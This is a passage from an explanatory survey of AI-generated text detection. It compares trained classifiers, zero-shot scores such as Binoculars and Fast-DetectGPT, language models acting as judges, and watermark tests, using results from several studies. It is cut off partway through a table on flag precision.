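David concludes that classifiers trained on newer models generally detect text from older ones better than the reverse. That fits most of the OpenAI results, but not those for Opus 3. The Opus classifier caught 58% of Sonnet 4's texts, while the Sonnet 4 classifier caught 48% of Opus's. Classifiers trained on each of the three Sonnet models caught between 79% and 92% of the texts from the other two. Opus was the oldest of the four models and the only one that was not a Sonnet model, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

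These failures do not necessarily contradict the high scores in *Detecting the Machine*, because a classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss many texts at a strict threshold. David did not train on one company's models and test on the other's, so his tables do not measure transfer between the two families.

### Habits that models share

The simplest explanation for successful transfer is that chat models write alike. They learn from overlapping data, and their developers train them to give clear and helpful answers. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers could recognise Llama's by the same tidy structure and stock phrases.

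A classifier could also transfer to new models by learning what the human texts in its dataset look like. If the human answers are full of typing errors and personal asides, it can flag any text without them. It would then recognise text from every new chat model, but it would also flag people who write differently from the humans in the training data, such as careful writers. The high false positive rates on ELI5 fit this explanation better. Both explanations may be true, and only tests with new human writers can show how much each contributes to a classifier's success.

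### Traits that belong to one model

Each model's writing also has traits of its own. Antoun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 43 models, or a human, wrote a text. Its F1 was 17.7%, where guessing would give about 2%. For identifying only the model family, the F1 was 37%. Most confusion was between models from the same family, often of similar size. These traits are faint in a short text, but if a classifier is trained on only one model, nothing in the training discourages it from relying on them.

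Models from the same developer do not reliably share such traits. *Detecting the Machine* also tested simple classifiers trained on text embeddings. One trained on Llama 2 text had an AUROC of 0.992 on Llama 2 text but 0.818 on Llama 3.1 text. Another, trained on text from the larger Qwen2.5 model, had an AUROC of 0.941 on text from the smaller one. The two Qwen models belong to the same generation, which may matter more than having the same developer.

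Researchers have had limited success predicting transfer from measurable differences between models. Xia and colleagues compared 80 features of language with their classifiers' accuracy. For transfer between models, the strongest overall correlation was 0.416 with DeBERTa, for the use of past tenses, and 0.385 with RoBERTa, for the pronoun "it". These features account for about 17% and 15% of the variation in accuracy, respectively.

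Some correlations were much stronger within a single model and dataset. In product reviews written by Llama, for example, the number of short sentences correlated with transfer between prompts at above 0.7. But the researchers picked the strongest of 80 features for each grid of 36 results, and that selection could produce a correlation of around 0.4 by chance. When the dataset changed, no feature remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. These correlations also don't show that tense or sentence length causes a classifier to fail. Researchers could test that for tense by changing only the tenses in a set of texts and checking whether the classifier's scores change.

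*Detecting the Machine* found a weak tendency for a classifier trained on ChatGPT to lose less accuracy on models whose text differed more from ChatGPT's, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The paper measured the distance between models in DeBERTa's internal representation, and accuracy by AUROC. The six correlations between distance and loss of accuracy ran from −0.30 to −0.44, and only one was statistically significant. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT but among the hardest to recognise.

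The researchers suggest that similarity to ChatGPT confuses the classifier, but text that closely resembles the AI examples should be easier to label as AI. The evidence is also limited. Five classifiers and five models give 25 results but only five separate distances, so something peculiar to Qwen could produce the whole pattern.

### When training on several generators helps

Training on text from several models makes it harder for a classifier to rely on the traits of any single model. It helps most when the training models cover the range in which a new model is likely to fall. Pu and colleagues trained robust detectors on pooled text from several medium-sized models. Antoun and colleagues found that training only on large models weakened detection of small ones, which suggests including both.

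David's OpenAI table suggests the same for different generations. The GPT-3.5 classifier detected 92% of GPT-4o's texts, and the o4-mini classifier detected 96% of GPT-4.1's. Training one classifier on both GPT-3.5 and o4-mini, the two ends of the range, might therefore let it detect text from all four models, although David did not test this. A later model's text could still be too different for it to detect, as o4-mini's was for the GPT-3.5 classifier.

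David trained pooled classifiers on each company's four models separately and on all eight together. These used a larger DeBERTa model with extra training on borderline texts, and he set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier trained only on OpenAI models caught 72.9% of GPT-4o's texts on average, while the one trained on both companies' models caught 38.0%. David takes this as a sign that mixing model families makes strict thresholds harder to meet.

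The results vary too much between training runs to support that conclusion. For each of the eight models, one run of the combined classifier caught between 67% and 90% of texts, while the other two caught at most 21%. The combined classifier's disadvantage also largely disappears at another threshold. When David required each classifier to catch 90% of the AI texts, the combined classifier wrongly flagged 0.53% to 0.60% of human texts for the four OpenAI models, and the OpenAI-only classifier flagged 0.23% to 1.16%. Every model in these tests was also in the training data, so they test whether covering more models makes detection worse, not whether it helps with a new model.

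Combining several classifiers is another option. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* averaged the probabilities from four classifiers trained on the same features and tested the combination on a separate dataset that included texts from GPT-3.5 and Claude. Flagging every text in that dataset as AI-written would give an F1 of about 80%. For PAN, the F1 rose from 64.0% with the best single classifier to 94.6% with the combination. For COLING, it rose from 78.6% to 87.1%. The paper does not give the other three classifiers' scores on this dataset, so one of them may have transferred well on its own.

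Training on more models won't prevent false positives if the human examples are too narrow. A classifier trained on eight models and one Reddit forum may recognise text from a ninth model but still flag human writing that differs from the forum's posts. For a school, the most useful addition to the training data may be essays its own students wrote before chatbots existed, with some held back to set the threshold for flagging text.

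## How well do detectors that need no training work across models?

A zero-shot detector isn't trained on example texts, so it can't learn patterns specific to one generator or forum. Its results still depend on the generator, because the generator's word choices determine how probable the text is under the scoring model.

### Log-likelihood and rank

The simplest score is the average log-likelihood. The scoring model computes the probability p of each token given the tokens before it, and the detector averages the natural logarithms over the N tokens:

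L = (1/N) × Σ log p

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.30, and the mean, L, is −1.46. The detector flags a text when L is above a threshold. Perplexity is e^(−L), here 4.3, so a detector that flags low perplexity is equivalent.

Log-rank averages the logarithm of each token's rank in the scoring model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. If three tokens rank first, second and eighth, the average is (0 + 0.69 + 2.08) / 3 = 0.92. AI text should have a lower average than human text.

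Detectors using either score mislabel predictable human writing as AI-written and less predictable AI writing as human. On the eight-language DetectRL-X dataset, Wu and colleagues found that the best threshold for L was about −2.00. A human author's formal acknowledgments scored −1.79, so the detector labelled them AI-written. An AI-written letter in an old-fashioned style, dated 1892, scored −2.19 and passed as human.

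### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A language model tends to write text near a local peak of its own probability, so small changes should make AI text less probable. Changes to human text should make less difference. This drop around the peak is what "probability curvature" refers to. A second model replaces some of the words to create the altered versions, and the score is

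(L of the original − mean L of the altered versions) / standard deviation of their L

Suppose a text has an L of −1.8 and three altered versions have L values of −2.1, −2.2 and −2.3. The altered versions' L values have a mean of −2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the text's score is 4. A human text with an L of −2.1, whose altered versions had the same L values, would score 1.

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model must read every altered version of the text. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the original text and, at each position, compares the log-probability of the actual token with the average for tokens drawn from the model there.

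In the earlier weather example, "overcast" had a probability of 0.5 and "grey" and "windy" had 0.25 each. The log-probability of a random draw has a mean of −1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Over 100 independent positions like this one, a text that uses the most likely word 65 times has a total log-probability 10.4 above the mean. The standard deviation of the total is 3.5, so the text's score is 3. A writer who uses the most likely word only 40 times scores −2.

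### Binoculars

An unusual subject can make AI text look improbable to any scoring model. Binoculars corrects for this with two related models, usually a base model and its instruction-following version. It divides the text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other:

B = [−Σ log p(actual token)] / [−Σ Σ p(v) × log q(v)]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities. The outer sums run over the positions in the text, and the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A low B suggests AI writing.

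In the weather example, suppose the second model gives "overcast" and "grey" probabilities of 0.4 each and "windy" 0.2. The log cross-perplexity at that position is then 1.09. The word "overcast" contributes 0.69 to the numerator, so B there is 0.64. With "windy" instead, B would be 1.27.

Dividing log-perplexity by log cross-perplexity, as Binoculars does, can change which text looks more AI-written. For example, an AI text on an odd subject might have a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a log cross-perplexity of 3.0, while a plain human text has 2.0 for both. Log-likelihood alone makes the human text look more AI-written because its log-perplexity is lower. With Binoculars, the AI text correctly gets the lower score, 0.8 against 1.0 for the human text.

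### Why the generator still matters

These calculations would be most reliable if the scoring model were the generator. A tester usually can't get a commercial model's probabilities, and often doesn't know which model to suspect. Suppose the generator writes with the weather probabilities above, but the scoring model gives "grey" 0.5 and the other two words 0.25 each. The generator writes "grey" only 25 times in 100. If the models disagreed this way at every position, the text's average Fast-DetectGPT score would be −5, compared with 0 if the two models matched exactly.

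A second difficulty is that the score depends on the temperature used to generate the text. Text drawn at a temperature of 1 from the scoring model itself averages 0 because it has no surplus of likely words, so detection depends on human text scoring below 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the generator squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of "overcast" from 0.5 to 0.67 and the average score to 3.3. A threshold between 0 and 3.3 would therefore catch most of the text written at a temperature of 0.5 and miss most of the text written at 1, although the same model wrote both.

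Someone must also set the threshold on sample texts. Wu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of L for several kinds of text. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these figures give an estimate of how well L separates the classes:

| Texts | Mean L, human | Mean L, AI | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | −2.44 | −1.87 | 0.85 |
| General web text | −2.08 | −1.90 | 0.65 |
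| English | −2.48 | −2.11 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | −2.47 | −2.26 | 0.62 |

The best threshold for academic writing was −2.21. By the same estimate, it would wrongly flag about 29% of human academic texts and 65% of human web texts. Detection also depends on text length. A threshold of −2.00, chosen for 512-token texts, would catch about 69% of AI texts of that length but only 24% of 64-token AI texts.

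### Results on new generators

Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the scoring model for DetectRL-X, and its instruction-following version for methods that needed a second model. Qwen-Max, one of the dataset's four generators, belongs to the same family. When they tested on new generators, they set the thresholds using labelled texts from other generators.

The table shows macro-F1. With two equally common classes, random guessing scores about 50%, and giving every text the same label scores 33%. With three classes, these scores are 33% and 17%.

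| Detector | Two classes, familiar generators | Two classes, new generator | Same, threshold set for 1% FPR | Three classes, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 66.9% | 66.0% | 38.1% | 41.1% |
| Log-rank | 67.2% | 66.1% | 39.9% | 41.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2% | 54.1% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 75.9% | 59.8% | 45.7% |

A new generator made almost no difference to these detectors' scores, as one would hope, since they fit only a threshold. But they were weak to begin with, while the trained classifiers scored above 99% on the same two-class test.

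The strict threshold is closer to what a school would need. If the false positive rate stayed at 1% on the test texts, Binoculars' macro-F1 of 59.8% means it caught about 30% of the AI texts. Log-likelihood caught about 5%.

Binoculars' 45.7% is better than guessing among three classes, though it would be worse than guessing between two. The third class was AI-edited human text. Wu and colleagues gave each detector two thresholds and assigned the scores between them to this class, which assumes that edited text scores between human and AI text. But polished human text had a mean L of −1.828 and AI text had −1.831, so no pair of thresholds on L could separate the two well.

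Fast-DetectGPT did surprisingly poorly. It scored 49.3% on English alone, so the mixture of languages can't be the main reason. The scoring model may have been a poor match for these generators, but only a test with other scoring models could confirm that.

*Detecting the Machine* had better results with much older scoring models. It used five versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, each with at most 1.5 billion weights, to measure the perplexity of human answers and of answers by ChatGPT or Mistral-7B. Perplexity separated human from AI answers with an AUROC of about 0.91. The AI answers had lower perplexity, which the paper calls an "inversion", although log-likelihood detectors assume this pattern. The paper attributes it to the scoring models and the generators having learned from some of the same text.

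On the same scale, log-likelihood reached only about 0.75 on DetectRL-X's English texts. The generators' settings and prompts may account for part of the gap. Mistral sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which lowers perplexity. DetectRL-X prompted its generators to write creatively and in a personal style, which probably raises it. A good result on Mistral at one setting may therefore not hold at another.

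### Calibrating the scores

Token scores are also noisy because the generator chooses tokens partly at random. An AI text contains some improbable tokens, and a detector that simply averages the scores counts each one as evidence of a human writer. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) try to correct the token scores before a detector combines them.

They found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, and that scores vary most near the start of a text. They also derived both patterns mathematically for a very simple single-layer language model. Their method treats each token as having a hidden label, human or machine, and looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is higher when a label conflicts with the token's own score or with its neighbours' labels, but neighbours near the start of the text count for less.

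Suppose a token has a machine probability of 0.4 and both neighbours are clearly machine-like. Based on the token's score alone, the penalty is −log 0.4 = 0.92 for the label "machine" and −log 0.6 = 0.51 for "human". If disagreeing with the neighbours adds more than 0.41 to the penalty for "human", then "machine" has the lower penalty.

Checking every combination of labels would be impossible for a long text, so the method uses an approximation that repeatedly updates each token's probability using those of its neighbours. The method adds only a 2×2 table of weights to an existing detector and takes little extra computation. Wu, Cheung and colleagues report significant gains over the uncalibrated detectors, including in tests across language models.

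A calibrated detector needs some training because its four weights must be fitted, but four weights are too few to memorise much of a generator's style. Smoothing reduces random errors in single tokens, but it cannot correct for a new generator that makes every token look less probable, because neighbouring tokens all shift together. The tester would still need a new threshold.

A follow-up by the same group, *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026), adds information from the whole text, such as how much the scores vary between distant positions. It notes that human text shows similar relations between tokens, so smooth scores alone are not a sign of AI writing.

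### Asking a language model

A tester can also paste a text into a chatbot and ask whether an AI wrote it, which requires no token probabilities, examples or numerical threshold. This worked badly in the first tests. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) describes experiments in which ChatGPT misclassified about half of the AI texts as human, and GPT-4 misclassified about 95% of the human texts as AI-written.

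*Detecting the Machine* tested several open models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two possible answers. The table shows their AUROC on the two-class task with no examples in the prompt.

| Model asked | ChatGPT's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.812 | 0.810 |

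GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 0.909 on Mistral's answers. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the last three models in the table worse. Llama 3.1's AUROC on ChatGPT's answers fell from 0.730 to 0.503.

The wording of the question also mattered. Llama 2 tended to answer "no" regardless of the text, so the researchers asked whether a human had written the text and subtracted the model's average preference for each answer. Before these and other corrections, its AUROC was between 0.363 and 0.705. Asking the model to reason before answering raised the AUROC to 0.878 and 0.898, but each of these tests used only 30 texts.

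The newest models are far better detectors. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (September 2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and detectors. They took 1,000 human texts from M4GT-Bench, a public dataset, and had each model write 1,000 texts from prompts that typically asked for 150 to 300 words. One prompt asked for an explanation of the ideal gas law, and another asked for a dialogue about academic pressure. The researchers also told the models to write continuous prose without headings or lists, and requested a temperature of 1.

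Each model then judged every text. The prompt asked whether the text "is generated by large language models or by a human" and required the answer "human" or "machine" with an explanation. The experiment produced 233,428 usable answers, about 97% of the total. This table shows the two-class accuracy for four of the generators:

| Model asked | GPT-4o's text | Llama 3.3's text | Mixtral's text | DeepSeek-V3's text |
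|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (from Mistral) | 55.6% | 59.2% | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 67.5% | 60.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.4% | 70.8% | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 76.8% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.9% | 93.2% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Accuracy depended much more on which model judged the text than on which model wrote it. Averaged over all 15 generators, accuracy ranged from 48.0% for GPT-3.5 to 98.8% for GPT-5.5 and 99.2% for Gemini 3.1. GPT-3.5 classified almost every text as human. GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 imply that it wrongly flagged about 44% of the human texts as AI-written.

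GPT-5.5's accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.0% for every generator, including seven other models released in 2026. Gemini's lowest result, 94.2%, was on its own text.

*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of six models, found that models recognise their own text better than other models' text. Yuan and colleagues found no general advantage for a model's own text. Four of their 15 models did significantly better on their own text than on text from other models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse. Naming the exact generator is harder still. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance when asked which of ten models wrote a text.

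### Could the dataset explain the result?

All 15 test sets in the September study contain the same 1,000 human texts. If something unusual about those texts makes them easy to identify as human, it raises the accuracy for every generator at once. A detector could score nearly 100% by identifying those texts and labelling everything else "machine", without measuring any feature of AI writing.

The texts may well have such features. One human text in the study's examples has parts missing. GPT-5.5 took the gaps for extraction or formatting errors and answered "human". The AI texts have no such damage. The two classes may also differ in subject and genre, although the study describes the prompts as matched to the human texts. For prompt 43, the study's examples include a human-written history of Brentford Football Club and AI-written dialogues about academic pressure. Yuan and colleagues also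 do not report matching the human and AI texts by length.

M4GT-Bench was also public before the newest models appeared. They may have met its human texts during training, perhaps with their labels.

Some evidence counts against these explanations. The detectors had no training on this dataset, so they could use a formatting clue only if they had already learned what it indicated. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 made many errors on the same texts, so the clues can't have been obvious to every model. But newer models may be better at detecting damaged text as well as AI writing.

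The setup can matter a lot. In the earlier study, by Ji and colleagues, Qwen2-72B had an average F1 of 63.9%. In the September study, which used the same human texts and a similar question, a Qwen model of the same size averaged 2.5% because it called nearly every text human. The two studies may define F1 differently, but even macro-F1 would be only about 34% for a detector that behaved this way. The September study lists the model as Qwen2.5 and used newly generated AI texts and a stricter answer format. Any of these differences could have contributed to the lower score.

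The models' explanations don't establish which clues they used. Ji and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's explanations, and the checkers rejected 37 of the 78 for human texts it had labelled correctly. In the September study, coherence or transitions appeared in 83% of Mixtral's explanations for AI texts it detected and in 86% of those for AI texts it missed.

A better test would keep the AI texts but replace the human ones with new answers to the same prompts, written by students under supervision at the same length and in the same plain format. If GPT-5.5 and Gemini still flagged only 1% or 2% of the human answers, neither damaged text nor familiarity with a public dataset could explain their accuracy.

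## Which detector is most accurate on the same text?

Scores from separate studies can't show which kind of detector is most accurate, because the studies use different texts, text lengths and thresholds. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) compares keyed watermark tests, a trained classifier and zero-shot detectors on the same answers, and also tests combinations of them.

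### The experiment

The two Google DeepMind researchers used instruction-following versions of Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The prompts were 5,233 instructions from Dolly and 4,855 test questions from the Reddit forum ELI5, two collections that also include human answers. Each model answered every prompt once with each watermark, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens removed from the list of candidates. The main results use only the first 100 tokens (about 75 words) of each answer.

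The watermarks were Aaronson's rule, the version of it that reuses a list of 256 sets of random numbers, the green list at three strengths, and the researchers' own design. Their design draws 1,024 candidates for each token and uses the key to choose among them, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities.

Each watermark test competed with several detectors that had no key:

- *Log-likelihood*, with the generator itself as the scoring model.
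- *Binoculars*, with two versions of Falcon-7B.
- *RADAR*, an existing AI-text classifier whose makers trained it against a paraphrasing model that tried to evade it.
- *RoBERTa*, which Bahri and Wieting trained on answers to about 83,000 other ELI5 questions. For each question, it saw one unmarked answer from the generator as a positive example, and the human answer and the other model's answer as negatives.

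In the first comparison, half of the test texts were watermarked and half were human answers to the same prompts. Bahri and Wieting chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on one collection, then measured accuracy on the other, so a detector tested on Dolly used the threshold chosen on ELI5.

### Gemma's answers

The table shows accuracy on Gemma's answers to the Dolly prompts. The last column combines the watermark score with RoBERTa's score.

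| Watermark | Watermark test | Log-likelihood | Binoculars | RoBERTa | Watermark and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | 90.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Bahri and Wieting's design | 89.9% | 92.2% | 93.2% | 85.2% | 98.6% |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0% | 91.5% | 93.4% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 98.2% |
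| Aaronson's rule, reused list | 61.0% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Binoculars beat the watermark test for every watermark, although it had no key and its scoring models came from a different developer. RADAR was much weaker, at 72% to 73%.

Raising δ from 0.5 to 3 increased the green-list test's accuracy from barely better than guessing to 90.2%. It also slightly reduced the accuracy of the other detectors, by 1.5 percentage points for log-likelihood, 2.4 for Binoculars and 3.7 for RoBERTa. A strong watermark often replaces a likely red token with a less likely green one, so the text is less predictable to a scoring model. The text also looks less like the unwatermarked answers RoBERTa was trained on. The combined detector still improved as δ rose, because the watermark score gained more accuracy than RoBERTa lost.

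### Mistral's answers reverse the order

On text generated by Mistral, the watermark test was usually the best single detector. This table shows how accurately Aaronson's rule told generated text from human answers for all four combinations of model and prompts.

| Detector | Gemma, Dolly | Gemma, ELI5 | Mistral, Dolly | Mistral, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark test | 90.4% | 90.3% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
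| Log-likelihood | 91.7% | 96.6% | 67.1% | 62.9% |
| Binoculars | 93.1% | 98.6% | 75.0% | 67.9% |
| RADAR | 72.9% | 85.8% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 86.0% | 98.7% | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| Watermark and Binoculars | 96.8% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| Watermark and RoBERTa | 98.3% | 99.1% | 79.2% | 99.9% |

The watermark test's accuracy stayed between 90% and 99%, while log-likelihood ranged from 63% to 97%. The main exception to the watermark test's lead on Mistral was the weakest green list (δ = 0.5), where the test was 61.0% accurate on Dolly, compared with 73.4% for Binoculars.

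Mistral's answers probably had higher entropy, which strengthens a watermark but makes detectors that look for predictable text less accurate. The sampling settings may have contributed, since *Detecting the Machine* sampled Mistral at a lower temperature and found that perplexity worked well. But entropy is unlikely to explain everything, because Bahri and Wieting found that log-likelihood became more accurate on Gemma's higher-entropy answers.

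### Combining two scores

The most accurate combination used logistic regression, which turns the watermark score w and the other detector's score d into one probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bw + cd))

Training sets the numbers a, b and c. A text with a middling watermark score can still get a high p if the other detector's score is high. Bahri and Wieting fitted the regression on the collection they were not testing on. A small neural network did about as well, while a decision tree was less reliable.

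They also tried cascades, which run the watermark test first because it takes little computation. A one-sided cascade flags a text if its watermark score is high enough and otherwise runs the second detector. A two-sided cascade also clears texts with very low watermark scores at the first step. With Aaronson's rule and Binoculars, accuracy on Gemma's Dolly answers was 94.8% for the one-sided cascade, 95.0% for the two-sided one and 96.8% for logistic regression. For the stronger watermarks, the first step typically settled 20% to 40% of texts, so the slower detector didn't have to run on them.

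RoBERTa was less accurate than Binoculars or log-likelihood on Dolly, yet combining it with the watermark score gave the highest accuracy. For Aaronson's rule, adding Binoculars' score to the watermark score raised accuracy 3.7 points above the better of the two alone, while adding RoBERTa's raised it 8 points. Bahri and Wieting attribute this to RoBERTa supplying information that the watermark score lacks. RoBERTa's accuracy hardly depends on entropy, so it can detect the predictable answers that the watermark test misses.

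That explanation may account for some of the gain, but not all of it. With the green list at δ = 0.5, the watermark score was almost useless, yet combining it with RoBERTa's score raised accuracy from 85.9% to 96.2%. Binoculars gained nothing from the same watermark score. The problem was probably RoBERTa's own threshold. RoBERTa separated ELI5's human and Gemma answers almost perfectly, so many thresholds would have worked about equally well there. The one chosen happened to suit Dolly badly, and logistic regression set a better one.

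Two other results support this. When the researchers resampled the ELI5 texts used to set the threshold, RoBERTa's accuracy on Dolly had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the combination. At δ = 0.5, combining the scores showed no benefit on a measure that does not depend on a preset threshold. A logistic regression on RoBERTa's score alone would have separated the effect of the new cutoff from that of the watermark. As a rough guide, the combination was 96.2% accurate with the weakest green list and 98.3% with Aaronson's rule, so a useful watermark score more than halved the remaining errors.

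A combination can also be worse than the watermark test alone. On Mistral's Dolly answers, adding RoBERTa's score reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 79.2%. The regression gave that score a large weight because RoBERTa was 94.4% accurate on ELI5, but its accuracy on Dolly was only 62.1%. Combining Aaronson's rule with Binoculars was safer, with an accuracy of at least 96.8% in all four tests. Anyone who builds a combined detector needs to fit it on writing similar to the texts it will check.

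### When the other texts are also AI-written

Bahri and Wieting repeated the Gemma tests with Mistral's answers in place of the human ones. They left out Binoculars and RADAR, which are designed to detect AI writing in general, so there is no reason to expect them to flag Gemma's answers more often than Mistral's.

| Detector, Aaronson's rule, Dolly | Human answers as negatives | Mistral's answers as negatives |
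|---|---|---|
| Watermark test | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 91.7% | 83.7% |
| RoBERTa | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Watermark and log-likelihood | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Watermark and RoBERTa | 98.3% | 97.9% |

The watermark test's results hardly changed, as expected from theory, because neither Mistral's text nor the human text was written with the key. The log-likelihood detector lost eight points because Gemma also assigns fairly high probability to Mistral's text.

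RoBERTa improved by ten points, but its training negatives included Mistral's answers, so it had already learned to tell the two models apart. The result therefore doesn't show how well it works on an unfamiliar model. The improvement also suggests that Dolly's human answers caused many of its earlier errors, much as human answers from a new dataset did in *Detecting the Machine*.

The experiment's negatives include no unmarked text from the same model, so all these results measure whether Gemma or Mistral wrote an answer, not whether the answer carries a watermark. RoBERTa was trained on unmarked Gemma answers labelled as positive, so it would probably flag most of them. Log-likelihood probably would too. Of the single detectors here, only the watermark test could be expected to separate Gemma's marked answers from its unmarked ones.

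### The effects of entropy and length

To measure the effect of entropy, Bahri and Wieting had the model answer each prompt four times without a watermark. They calculated the entropy of the next token at each of the first 100 positions, averaged it over the four answers, and added up the 100 averages. They then sorted the prompts into five equal groups by this total.

The watermark test was about ten percentage points less accurate on the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy than on the fifth with the highest. Combining the watermark score with RoBERTa's helped most on the low-entropy prompts, and in one setting raised accuracy on the lowest fifth from 75% to over 95%.

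The researchers also cut the answers to lengths between 25 and 250 tokens. All the detectors except RoBERTa improved sharply with length. RoBERTa did well even on very short texts, probably because its training included a half-length copy of every example. Using 100 tokens for the main results therefore favours RoBERTa, and the watermark test would do better on a full-length essay.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) measured how text length affects detection of SynthID-Text watermarks on two models. It compared watermarked with unwatermarked model output, so the detector could not succeed by recognising AI writing. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, the AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57, close to guessing, because code leaves few choices of token and most of the samples were short.

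Wang and Li detected almost all of their SynthID-Text samples at the same false positive rate. They generated the text with small models, which probably left more freedom in word choice, so a watermark's detection rate means little without the model and settings used to measure it.

OpenAI's figures for textGrain are higher than those in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news article that includes an interview with textGrain's lead researcher, Xiang Li, gives the same two percentages. The textGrain results can't be fairly compared with those for SynthID-Text because the models and passages were different.

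Li's explanation of textGrain shows why entropy limits it too. In Li's simplified example, the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold" after "Today's weather is very". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. With any one key, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88. OpenAI limits this loss, so the watermark can't remove all the entropy. Li also warned that settings tuned on English need adjusting for Chinese, so the rates measured in one language may not hold in another.

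Doubling the text length improved detection less in both sets of results than a simple calculation predicts. If every text had the same entropy, the average z would grow with the square root of the length. A detector that caught 39% of 200-token passages should then catch about 72% at 400 tokens, but the measured rate was 56% to 59%. One that caught 80% should catch about 98%, but the measured rate was 95%. This is probably because entropy varies between texts, and some passages are so predictable that 200 more tokens add little evidence.

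All these rates are for unedited text, and rewriting weakens detection.

### What accuracy on balanced data hides

When half of the test texts are AI-written, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of other texts that the detector clears. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others is 90% accurate, and so is one that catches 81% and wrongly flags 1%. A school that wants to avoid false accusations would much prefer the second.

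Bahri and Wieting also report a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 1%. On their scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. If they used the standard formula for this scale, each value converts to the average true positive rate over those false positive rates. The table shows the converted values for Aaronson's rule on Dolly, with human answers as negatives.

| Detector | Gemma, partial AUROC | Gemma, average TPR | Mistral, partial AUROC | Mistral, average TPR |
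|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark test | 78.9 | 58% | 96.2 | 92% |
| Log-likelihood | 72.3 | 45% | 50.8 | 2% |
| Binoculars | 56.5 | 13% | 56.2 | 13% |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 85% | 76.5 | 53% |
| Watermark and RoBERTa | 96.3 | 93% | 97.1 | 94% |

Binoculars was the most accurate single detector on Gemma's answers, but at these strict thresholds it caught only about 13% of them. It must have rated some human answers at least as machine-like as most of Gemma's. RoBERTa had the worst accuracy of these four single detectors but the best partial AUROC, because it ranked the texts well but had a poor threshold. The combination with RoBERTa that did so badly on Mistral's answers has the highest score here for the same reason.

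The partial AUROC gives RoBERTa an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because the calculation uses the correct labels of the test texts to find each false positive rate. A school would have to set RoBERTa's threshold on other human writing, which might differ from its students' writing. In the experiment, a threshold set on one collection of human answers worked poorly on another.

The watermark test avoids this problem because its threshold comes from a formula. For Aaronson's rule and 100-token texts, a threshold of about 125 should give a false positive rate of 1% on ELI5, Dolly and the students' essays alike, apart from the problems with repetition and reused keys described earlier. Bahri and Wieting's accuracy figures don't reflect this advantage, because they chose the watermark test's threshold from sample texts, as they did for the other detectors.

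A combined score loses this advantage, because no formula can predict the errors of one of its detectors. The one-sided cascade flags a text if either detector does, so its false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates. Flagging only the texts that both detectors flag keeps the watermark test's limit on false positives, but misses every AI-written text that either detector misses.

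### How many flags are correct

As an earlier example showed, false flags can outnumber correct ones when few texts are watermarked. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 80%, the rate that Rijo reports for textGrain at 200 tokens, and checks 10,000 texts:

| Share of texts that are watermarked | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
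|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
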